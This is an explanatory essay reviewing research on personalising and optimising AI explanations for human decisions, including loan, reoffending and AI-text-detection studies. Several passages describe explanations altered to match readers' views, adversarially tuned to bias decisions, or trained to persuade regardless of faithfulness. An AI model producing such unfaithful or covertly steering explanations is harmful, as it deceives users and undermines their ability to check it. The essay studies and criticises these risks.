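Usefulness ratings would have been a poor guide to choosing a filter. People rated the AI as more useful only when they had given their own input, although this did not improve their decisions. The shared filter improved decisions on random reviews without making the AI seem more useful.

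Greying out a word still lets readers see that it influenced the prediction, but Lai and colleagues warn that hiding it would lose information about how the model works. A filter based on what a loan officer finds relevant would probably remove the age of the applicant's car, which was the largest factor in the decision to refuse her a loan. Lai and colleagues suggest choosing reasons to suit the reader's purpose instead. An applicant may need the factors she can change, while an engineer looking for faults may need the ones that seem strangest.

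### Changing the reasons to match the reader

Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, went further and changed how important the AI's reasons appeared to be. Their 167 participants first made decisions without help, and the researchers used these to estimate how much weight each person gave to each factor. In the main part of the study, participants made 50 more decisions. For each one, they made an initial choice, saw the AI's prediction and explanation, and then made a final choice.

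The prediction was always the AI's own. The weights in the explanation were a mixture:

displayed weights = α × user's weights + (1 − α) × AI's weights

The explanation shows the AI's weights when α is 0 and the user's when α is 1. Each person saw ten explanations at each of five values of α, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, without knowing that anyone had adjusted them.

Suppose the bank used this method to explain to a loan officer why it refused the applicant. Her car accounts for 44% of the points she lost, her debts for 31% and her missed payments for 25%. The officer ignores cars and gives debts and missed payments equal weight.

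| Factor | AI's weights (α = 0) | α = 0.25 | α = 0.75 | Officer's weights (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of car | 44% | 33% | 11% | 0% |
| Debts | 31% | 36% | 45% | 50% |
| Missed payments | 25% | 31% | 44% | 50% |

At α = 0.25, for example, the weight for debts is 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 31, or about 36%, which is enough to move the car out of first place. At α = 1, the officer would see the same weights whatever model the bank used, so she would learn nothing about this model from the explanation.

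The effect on people's decisions depended on the task. When people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, they agreed with the AI significantly more often at α = 0.75 and above. When they predicted whether someone would want another date with the same person, agreement rose at these levels and also at 0.25. When they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, agreement did not change significantly, but trust and satisfaction rose.

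More agreement does not necessarily mean more overreliance. But at high values of α, the AI's predictions were no better and the explanations revealed less about how it had made them, so people's only new reason to think the AI was right was that it seemed to think as they did.

In the results for reoffending, people trusted the system more after reading less accurate explanations, though they did not change their decisions. If that trust lasts, they might check the next recommendation less carefully. The experiment did not follow them long enough to find out.

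Yang and colleagues also found that matching made participants "more uniformly susceptible" to the AI's influence. This could weaken the common safeguard of having two people review the same decision. Suppose one loan officer cares mostly about debts and another about missed payments. If both see the AI's real weights, either might ask why a car matters so much. If the explanation shows each officer her own priorities instead, neither has a reason to ask, and their agreement looks like independent confirmation.

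A reader's own views can affect how she sees an explanation even when nobody has fitted it to her. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) studied people who judged bias in news articles with help from GPT. Their opinion of the AI depended partly on how clear its explanations were and how well these fitted their views. Their confidence rose even when the AI's answer differed from the reference label. However, their political leanings had little effect on their decisions, and explanations were more persuasive when they pointed to explicit evidence of bias in the article. Readers can check such evidence, although an accurate quotation can still support a poor conclusion.

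The mixing formula needs only a rough estimate of what a person considers important. A developer with a learned model of human behaviour could choose the displayed weights based on how they would affect the person's decision. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) is about this kind of model.

### Is it enough to tell people?

After the experiment, Yang and colleagues revealed the adjustment and asked participants what they thought of it. In the high-stakes case, 71.8% opposed it. 95.2% said disclosure was necessary, and 64.7% said it should be mandatory. People were more willing to accept the adjustment in subjective or low-stakes tasks, but they still expected to be told about it.

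These answers show what people want, but not whether disclosure would protect them, because no group in the main experiment knew about the adjustment while making decisions. A notice such as "We have personalised this explanation" might do little, because the loan officer still wouldn't know that the car has dropped from first place to last. A button that showed the original weights would let her see the difference, but only if she pressed it. Yang and colleagues recommend both disclosing the adjustment and giving people ways to verify explanations.

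For decisions like the bank's, disclosure would not make the altered weights acceptable. If an explanation is supposed to report why the bank refused someone, changing the weights makes it false, and disclosing the change doesn't correct it. Disclosure is better suited to changes that leave the reasons intact, such as using simpler vocabulary or shortening the list of reasons while keeping the full list available.

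### Does personality show who needs what?

The evidence so far gives little basis for fitting the form of an explanation to a reader's personality, such as by giving more detail to people who enjoy effortful thinking. A developer might hope to avoid these problems by changing only the form and leaving the reasons alone.

In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, people low and high in need for cognition did not differ significantly in accuracy. The researchers had expected the two groups to use the screen differently, with low scorers looking to the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy before its explanation. But both groups ranked the details of the loan as most important, the explanation second and the information about the AI last.

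A reanalysis suggests that the trait might matter in a narrower set of cases. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) combined data from the loan experiment and a study of job applications, covering 242 people in total. Some had seen explanations of the particular case, which scored each factor's contribution. Others had seen more general rules or summaries of how the model worked. The researchers looked at 133 decisions in which the AI was wrong and had expressed low confidence.

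The table shows how often people accepted these wrong predictions, first with a general explanation and then with a case-specific one. The last column gives the rates that the study's regression results imply for job applications.

| Need for cognition | Rates reported in the text | Rates implied by the regression |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 28% → 11% | 81% → 62% |
| High | 17% → 24% | 67% → 80% |

In both columns, case-specific explanations help low scorers and harm high scorers. Cau and Spano suggest that concrete details keep less analytical people from blindly copying the AI, while more analytical people may use the same details to convince themselves that its answer is right. This is plausible, but the two sets of rates differ too much for either to be a reliable estimate. If the 133 decisions were spread evenly over the four groups, the reported rise from 17% to 24% would amount to two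 or three decisions. The hypothesis was also only that the trait would matter, so the opposite pattern would have supported it too.

The AI's confidence had a clearer effect. In 1,066 decisions where the AI was right, high confidence nearly tripled the odds that people decided correctly, while a case-specific explanation raised them by about half. Adapting explanations to the AI's uncertainty may therefore be more useful than adapting them to the reader's personality. However, the AI's confidence would have to be accurate, because people in the loan experiment also tended to follow wrong predictions made with high confidence.

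*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* found that people's preferences among explanations varied with their characteristics, the situation and the mental effort involved. It compared people's ratings of six styles of explanation in written scenarios, including a loan refusal. One style listed every cause, while others compared the applicant with someone the bank had approved, with her own past, or with a hypothetical version of herself. Comparisons were not the most popular or understandable style overall, even though Miller's survey presents contrast as a basic feature of human explanation.

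### Changing only the tone

Language models make it easy to adjust an explanation's tone, which seems safer than changing its reasons. *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (Okoso, Yang and Baba, 2025) tested changes in tone in three experiments. People first made judgments without an explanation, then read a neutral one, and finally read the same content in an assigned tone. A neutral explanation might say that a 51-year-old with one earlier offence was unlikely to reoffend, while the humorous version called him "more into knitting than committing crimes".

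| Task | People | What changed with tone |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how much they wanted to see an invented film | 292 | No significant overall effect on ratings |
| Say how far they agreed with a controversial proposal | 338 | Agreement and confidence |
| Estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending | 215 | Confidence, but not the estimates |

For the controversial proposals, the humorous tone affected agreement differently from the neutral, formal and authoritative tones. Tone did not significantly affect how much people felt they knew about the subject. Changing the wording could therefore shift opinions without making people feel better informed.

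Some effects varied with age or gender. In the film experiment, older people tended to raise their ratings after reading a formal explanation and lower them after a romantic one. The link with age was not significant in the other two experiments. None of the five measured personality traits correlated significantly with the effect of tone in any experiment. The researchers tested many combinations, so even the link with age could be a coincidence.

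People also reacted differently to the same tone. One participant found the authoritative explanations of reoffending risk persuasive and logical, while another thought the extreme language made them less accurate. When asked about such adjustments in general, people hoped for clearer and more empathetic explanations and a wider range of perspectives, but they also worried about manipulation.

Users could choose a tone themselves, so the system would not have to infer their personalities. But developers would still need to test whether the chosen tone made users more likely to accept wrong answers. In *Critical or Compliant?*, a 2025 experiment with flawed explanations of moral judgments, people reported fewer errors when the wording was confident.

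### Agreeing on the decision or on the reasons

Someone can share your conclusion for reasons you reject, or share your reasons and reach the opposite conclusion. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated these two kinds of agreement in an experiment with 121 people. Participants completed a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. After each dilemma, they chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision.

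In one dilemma, the user must choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. These were the replies for a participant who valued caring for others more than achievement, with the share of choices that each type of adviser received across all the dilemmas:

| What the adviser shared with the participant | Advice | Reason | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows your friend that you care. | 31% |
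| Decision only | Go to the party | It shows competence and helps your reputation. | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay at home | Sustaining a friendship also means not overextending yourself. | 40% |

The most popular adviser recommended the opposite of what the participant's values seemed to favour, but used those values to argue for it. People may welcome a different conclusion if the adviser takes what they care about seriously. This is encouraging, given the worry that personalised assistants will only tell users what they want to hear.

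However, the researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking for it. Someone who values friendship may still have planned to skip the party, and would then have chosen an adviser who agreed with her completely. Also, no adviser differed on both the decision and the reasons, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a thoroughly different view.

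The preference changed when participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks, such as drafting a message or screening job candidates. Among those who chose an adviser, the one that matched only their reasons had led the fully matched one by 8 percentage points. In the new tasks it trailed by 6 points, although that gap was not statistically significant. People may like a challenge when they are thinking a problem over, but want more predictable decisions from a system that acts for them.

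The share of people who wanted no adviser was 12% when the AI would only give advice, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. Shared values evidently weren't enough to make people hand over a decision. Park and colleagues measured which advisers people chose, but not whether the advice led to better decisions.

### What tailoring should preserve

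The best argument for tailoring explanations is that some people cannot use the standard one. Red and blue highlights don't help a blind reader, and an applicant who is still learning the language may not understand a bank's list of financial terms. A single explanation also favours some people, usually those who most resemble the readers its designers had in mind. And if an applicant can't understand the explanation, she won't learn that the bank saw her case differently than she did.

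The blind reader needs text that her software can read aloud, and the language learner needs simpler words, but none of these readers needs a different account of what determined the decision. Yang and colleagues' experiment made a different kind of change by replacing the AI's priorities with the reader's. That removes much of the value of a second opinion, which is most useful when it includes something the reader had not considered.

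It can be hard to tell whether tailoring has changed an explanation's content or only its wording. Simplifying a letter usually means leaving something out, and a reason that the reader would find strange is easy to cut. Researchers could check by giving different readers differently tailored explanations of the same decision and asking them what would have reversed it. If readers of the technical version say that the applicant needed a newer car and readers of the simple version say that she needed to pay off her debts, the tailoring has changed the content.

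An explanation can also start with what the reader considers important and then add other factors. The loan officer who cares about debts and missed payments could read, "Her debts and missed payments counted against her, but the age of her car counted more than either." Learning that the car's age counted more gives the officer a reason to question the model.

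## Can training reward good decisions instead of approval?

Approval is easy to collect because a rater only has to say which of two explanations she prefers. A bank that wants its loan officers to make better decisions would have to reward explanations that help them decide correctly, which is harder to measure. Researchers have trained a language model on such a reward, and its explanations helped people more than those of a model trained on preferences. But the reward doesn't depend on how the model reached its own view, and someone with other aims could use the same technique to lead people to wrong decisions.

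### Liking an explanation and deciding well

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed people photographs of 24 plates of food and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave the right answer for 75% of the plates. It explained half of its answers with photographs of four similar plates, and the other half with a list of the ingredients it had recognised. These are the results for the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation:

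| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the AI that explained itself this way | 37% | 63% |
| Trusted it more | 35% | 65% |
| Decided correctly when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decided correctly when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The question had only two answers, so anyone who answered wrongly when the AI was wrong had given the same answer as the AI. This overreliance was 37% with the photographs and 52% with the lists. A developer who followed people's preferences would have chosen the lists. Overall accuracy would not have exposed the mistake, because the AI was wrong about only a quarter of the plates and accuracy with the two kinds of explanation differed by no more than two percentage points. People did do better with explanations, getting 74% of the plates right, compared with 68% with the AI's answer alone and 46% with no AI.

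People's preferences also depended on their task. Of another 183 people, who predicted the AI's answers instead of judging the food themselves, 62% preferred the similar plates. So did eight of 11 people who judged the food while thinking aloud. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that both activities made people study the explanations, which someone who just wants to finish a task can skip. Raters in preference training also have to study what they compare, so their choices may not match what users like, let alone what helps users.

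Tests of the app that predicts whether a driver is over the alcohol limit showed a similar gap between liking and performance. In the original experiment, reported in *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) divided 127 people into three groups and measured how well they predicted the app's decisions. Satisfaction and trust scores could range from 8 to 40.

| What people read | Predicted correctly | Satisfaction | Trust |
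|---|---|---|---|
| How a different fact would have changed the decision | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Which fact caused the decision | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| The decision only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Accuracy was slightly higher with counterfactual explanations (first row) than with causal ones (second row), but the difference could have been due to chance. Causal explanations got the lowest average ratings, so a developer relying on those ratings would have concluded that they were worse than no explanation. In later experiments, counterfactual explanations again gave people no advantage in predicting an AI system, but they did improve people's own decisions. Testing only how well people predict a system can therefore miss improvements in their decisions.

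One remedy is to ask for approval later. The bank's applicant may like her letter when it arrives but think much less of it after she has paid off her debts and been refused again. *RLHS* (2025) imitates this delay by showing evaluators the simulated consequences of an answer before they rate it. In three simulated advice tasks and in experiments with people, this training left users better off than ordinary RLHF did and kept their satisfaction high. But the simulated outcomes have to be realistic, which is harder when the consequences unfold over several stages.

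### Predicting how people will respond

A more direct approach is to predict what a person will decide after reading an explanation. The blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?: Explanations are a means to an end* criticises researchers for testing explanations against every general criterion they can think of, whatever the task. If explanations are meant to lead to good decisions, a developer needs to know how they affect decisions.

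Li and Yin (2024) built a model of this effect in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They had 272 people make 15 decisions each with help from an AI system. Depending on the task, people judged whether someone had a high income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a text was biased or toxic. Each person saw the AI's recommendation and a feature attribution. The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict a person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the attribution scores. Its accuracy ranged from 65% to 79% across the tasks.

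With such a network, a developer can search for the scores most likely to lead someone to a chosen decision. In the benign version, Li and Yin wanted people to follow the AI when it was probably right and overrule it when it was probably wrong. They chose the target decisions with a statistical method rather than using the correct answers. The method combines a person's independent judgment with the AI's prediction and is generally more accurate than either alone. They also required the scores to add up in favour of the AI's recommendation, so that an explanation would not openly contradict it. The scores could still make the case for the recommendation look weak when the target was to reject it.

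In three of the four tasks, new participants who saw the adjusted scores decided more accurately than those who saw ordinary LIME or SHAP scores. The exception was toxic text, where people with ordinary scores were already right more than 80% of the time. But the search for better scores did not use the AI model, so the scores that improved people's decisions did not measure what had influenced the model's recommendation.

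Li and Yin also tested what could happen if someone with bad intentions chose the targets. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations, but altered explanations made people's decisions significantly less fair to particular groups in three tasks. There was weaker evidence of the same effect in the fourth. In the income task, for example, the unfairness was between men and women.

Participants gave no sign of noticing anything unusual. They rated the helpful and the harmful explanations about the same as ordinary ones for transparency, usefulness, satisfaction and trust. A developer with only these ratings could not have told which explanations improved decisions and which made them unfair.

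### Training on the chance of a correct decision

Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, used predicted decisions to train the language model that writes the explanations, a method they call HD-RL. In their main experiment, people decided whether a person or an AI model had written a short social media post. The human posts came from Reddit and predated ChatGPT's release. To make the AI posts, GPT-5.4 summarised each human post and then wrote a new one from the summary, with instructions to sound like a real Reddit user.

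The explanations were lists of two to six hints, such as "Look for em dashes." They included no verdict, because the researchers worried that readers would simply adopt it.

The first step was to find out how people respond to hints. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions about 2,712 posts, with hints written by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3.1. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. They recognised 61.2% of the human posts but only 41.2% of the AI posts.

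Shu and colleagues used these decisions to train a simulator. An open model, Qwen 3.6, turns a post and its hints into a long list of numbers, and five small networks use the list to estimate how likely a reader is to say that an AI wrote the post. The simulator averages their estimates. The researchers tested whether it could predict which of two sets of hints for the same unfamiliar post had led more readers to the right answer. It was correct 64% of the time, counting ties as half, and 72% when reader accuracy differed by at least 25 percentage points between the sets. Each set had only about four readers, so some of the apparent errors were probably noise in the human data.

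The simulator then supplied the reward for training another copy of Qwen 3.6. Let *q* be its estimate of the chance that a reader will answer correctly. Training maximises the average of

log *q* − 0.04 × drift − 0.001 × length

where drift is the KL divergence from the starting model and length is the number of tokens. The model writes eight sets of hints for each post and learns to favour those that earn more than the others. It never sees the right answer when it writes, but the reward depends on it.

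The logarithm makes the worst cases count most. Raising *q* from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.69 to the reward, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.18, although each change would produce ten more correct decisions per 100 readers. This can conflict with average accuracy. Suppose the model could treat two posts in either of these ways:

| | Chance correct, post A | Chance correct, post B | Average accuracy | Sum of log *q* |
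|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very helpful on one post | 0.90 | 0.30 | 60% | −1.31 |
| Fairly helpful on both | 0.55 | 0.55 | 55% | −1.20 |

The reward favours the second row, even though readers would make more mistakes. That may be worthwhile if it prevents explanations that mislead nearly everyone, but Shu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't compared this reward with rewarding *q* directly.

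The length penalty is mild by comparison. An extra 100 tokens lower the reward by 0.1, so at *q* = 0.50 they make up for the penalty if they raise *q* to about 0.55. Crude length penalties can make a model leave out its doubts, but this reward also includes an estimate of whether the words help, so the model can still gain by stating a doubt that helps readers decide correctly.

### What happened when people used the hints

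In the final test, 1,277 people made 14,789 decisions about 678 new posts. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of seven conditions. The percentages estimate how often people were right, adjusted for differences between participants and between posts.

| Source of the hints | Human posts | AI posts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 55.0% | 45.4% | 50.2% |
| Untrained model | 59.9% | 42.4% | 51.2% |
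| Untrained model shown examples of good and bad hints | 63.3% | 42.6% | 53.1% |
| Model trained on people's preferences | 62.9% | 44.9% | 54.0% |
| Model trained to classify posts correctly itself | 61.1% | 48.2% | 54.7% |
| HD-RL with a language model in place of human readers | 61.9% | 48.3% | 55.2% |
| HD-RL | 66.7% | 60.8% | 63.8% |

HD-RL beat the best alternative by 8.6 percentage points, and most of its advantage came from AI posts. The seven conditions did not all run at the same time, so differences between visitors could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

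The preference-trained model is the most direct test of training for approval. Shu and colleagues collected 18,891 choices between pairs of hints and fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to them, as developers do for chatbots. People preferred the trained model's hints to those of the leading models 62.2% of the time. But people using these hints judged only 54.0% of posts correctly and were no better at recognising AI posts than people without hints.

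The choices contained almost no information about which hints would help. When an AI post had one set of hints that suggested an AI author and one that suggested a human, raters chose the correct set 50.8% of the time. They more clearly preferred longer sets, choosing the longer one 58.7% of the time when it had over 50 more words. Most people couldn't tell whether a human or an AI had written the posts, so they had little basis for judging which hints were good. Collecting more preferences from the same people would not have solved this.

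Replacing human readers with a language model worked slightly better than preference training. With the original hints, the model playing the reader judged 76.4% of posts correctly, compared with 51.3% for people, probably because it could already recognise AI writing. Its judgements therefore gave little indication of which hints a person would need. Similarly, in Hong and Roth's experiment on predicting GPT-4's answers, explanations helped language models far more than they helped people.

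Shu and colleagues repeated the process with speeches from the US Congress, asking people whether a Democrat or a Republican was speaking. They collected 11,615 new decisions and trained a new simulator and model. On 300 speeches the model had not seen, people were right 61.7% of the time with HD-RL's hints, 51.2% with hints from an untrained model shown examples, and 50.7% with the speech alone. The method evidently works for more than spotting AI writing, although this test did not include a preference-trained model.

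### Better evidence or a hidden verdict?

The training mainly changed which answer the hints pointed towards. The researchers had GPT-5.4 classify whether each set of hints described features people associate with human or AI writing. For AI-written posts, 81.4% of HD-RL's hints pointed towards an AI author, compared with less than 40% for every other method.

In one AI-written post, a student asks for help with a project and mentions that a scholarship depends on the result. The preference-trained model described the scholarship as a personal detail rarely found in AI writing. HD-RL's model quoted the same words as one of several "emotionally calibrated appeals". Readers can confirm that the words are in the post, but not which interpretation is right.

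People seem to have followed whichever interpretation they got. In the first stage of the study, they judged AI posts correctly 65.3% of the time when the hints pointed towards an AI, but only 37.3% of the time when they pointed towards a human. If people in the final test responded in the same way, HD-RL's hints would have produced an accuracy of

0.814 × 65.3% + 0.186 × 37.3% ≈ 60.1%

on AI posts. The actual figure was 60.8%. The change in direction alone is therefore enough to account for the result, without supposing that readers became better at weighing evidence.

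The model's hints can favor the right answer only if it can predict to some degree who wrote the post. A copy that the researchers trained to classify posts was right 85.6% of the time, so people who adopted its verdicts would have done much better than people with HD-RL's hints. The researchers left a plain verdict out of all seven conditions to preserve readers' independence, but hints that nearly always favor one answer still convey much of the verdict. Readers may then think they have worked out the answer for themselves.

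The hints can still help a teacher who suspects that a student used AI, because she needs reasons to discuss with the student, which a verdict alone doesn't provide. But if HD-RL's hints mostly convey the model's opinion, the teacher could mistake that opinion for independent evidence. An experiment could check this by giving readers misleading hints and measuring how often they still answer correctly. In the first stage, 62.7% of readers of such hints on AI posts answered incorrectly, compared with about 55% of people who saw no hints in the final test.

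### What the reward leaves out

HD-RL needs cases with known answers. Shu and colleagues knew whether a person or an AI had written each post because they had created the AI versions themselves. A bank has to wait months or years to learn whether borrowers repay, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If it used its officers' past decisions as the right answers, it would train the model to reproduce their mistakes.

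The method also depends on the simulator, which can be least reliable on the kind of hints that training favours. The simulator predicted that people would be right 71.2% of the time with HD-RL's hints, but they were right 63.7% of the time before adjustment. It did not overestimate overall accuracy for the other three trained models. It probably did so for HD-RL because training favours hints the simulator rates highly, including those it rates too highly. The simulator also predicted that HD-RL would lead the best alternative by 16 percentage points, nearly twice the actual lead, so new tests with people are essential.

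The reward does not depend on faithfulness. If an applicant would default on her loan, a false statement that she had missed ten payments could earn a high reward, because it would probably persuade the loan officer to refuse her. The reward also does not prevent the model from developing a code like the highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, which improved decisions but revealed nothing true about the model. A developer could add a faithfulness reward like the one Cheah and colleagues used, but the two rewards would sometimes conflict, and Shu and colleagues did not test this combination.

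The choice of which answer to reward matters even more. In the formula, *q* is the chance that a reader gives the right answer, but the calculation works the same way for any answer the developer chooses. For example, a lender could use records of what earlier applicants read and did to reward explanations that lead applicants to accept an expensive loan. Li and Yin therefore call for better protection of data on how people respond to AI systems.

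Well-meant targets can differ too. AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations* describes two experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, in which people made decisions about patients. Reinforcement learning adapted the help they received to improve either their immediate accuracy or their longer-term learning. Support designed for accuracy led to better decisions than always giving a recommendation with an explanation. But people can be more accurate with help without becoming more skilled. In Shu and colleagues' final test, people did not become significantly more accurate as they judged more posts, although most judged only a few.

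### Should explanations nudge people?

Choosing explanations for their effect on decisions is a form of nudging, or influencing a choice without removing any options. Fukuchi and Yamada (2024) openly take this approach in *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI*. Their system, X-Selector, is inspired by libertarian paternalism, the idea that one can steer people towards better choices while respecting their freedom to choose otherwise.

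X-Selector was tested in a simulated stock market. Participants started with three million virtual yen and traded one company's shares for 60 days. An AI predicted whether the price would rise, fall or stay about the same, and for each possibility the system could show one heat map and two sentences of justification. These nine explanations could be combined in 2⁹ = 512 ways. X-Selector predicted how each combination would affect the person's order, then showed the combination it expected to bring the order closest to the trade recommended by a second AI model. Participants never saw that recommendation.

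The results depended on how accurate the AI's predictions were. In a period when the predictions were right 75% of the time, people with X-Selector followed the hidden recommendations more closely and generally earned more than people who saw all nine explanations or only those for the most likely outcome. In a period when the predictions were right a third of the time, no better than chance, X-Selector did not bring people's decisions closer to the recommendations. People using it also did worse than those who saw all nine explanations, probably because the full set included reasons to doubt the AI.

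Fukuchi and Yamada suggest that people in the second period noticed the AI was unreliable and used their freedom to ignore its guidance. That is encouraging, but ignoring bad guidance did not make them good traders, and X-Selector had hidden some explanations that might have helped. Fukuchi and Yamada propose presenting explanations more neutrally when the AI is less accurate. The system would then have to detect when its predictions were poor, which is also when people most need protection from it.

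A second paper, *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?* (2024), examines how 51 people responded to a robot that emphasised some explanations by raising its voice and swinging its arm. This time the hidden recommendations were better than most people's own trades.

| Group | People | Response to the nudges | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aligned | 16 | Followed them closely | Highest |
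| Cautious | 10 | Traded little | Second |
| Delayed | 14 | Followed them, but too slowly when prices fell | Third |
| Contrarian | 11 | Often did the opposite at first | Lowest |

Fukuchi and Yamada take this variety as evidence that the nudges left people free to choose. They suggest stronger nudges for people who hesitate when a decision is urgent, and weaker ones for people who do the opposite of what the system recommends. But someone who hesitates may have noticed a mistake, and a stronger nudge would make it harder to act on that doubt. The experiment couldn't test this because the recommendations were good, and the researchers call for tests with a less reliable AI.

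The best defence of nudging is that no explanation is neutral. The untrained models in Shu and colleagues' study also influenced readers, usually towards thinking that a person had written the post, although nobody had intended this. If explanations will influence people anyway, a developer may as well train models to write explanations that lead people towards the truth.

That argument supports measuring the influence, but it doesn't justify hiding it. The traders could reject any suggestion, but they didn't see every explanation or know which decision the system was steering them toward. A bank could tell its loan officer, "The system recommends refusal and chose these reasons to support it," and let her read the other reasons too. She might follow the recommendation less often than if the nudge were hidden, even when the recommendation was right. But she would know she was reading only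 one side and could look for the other.
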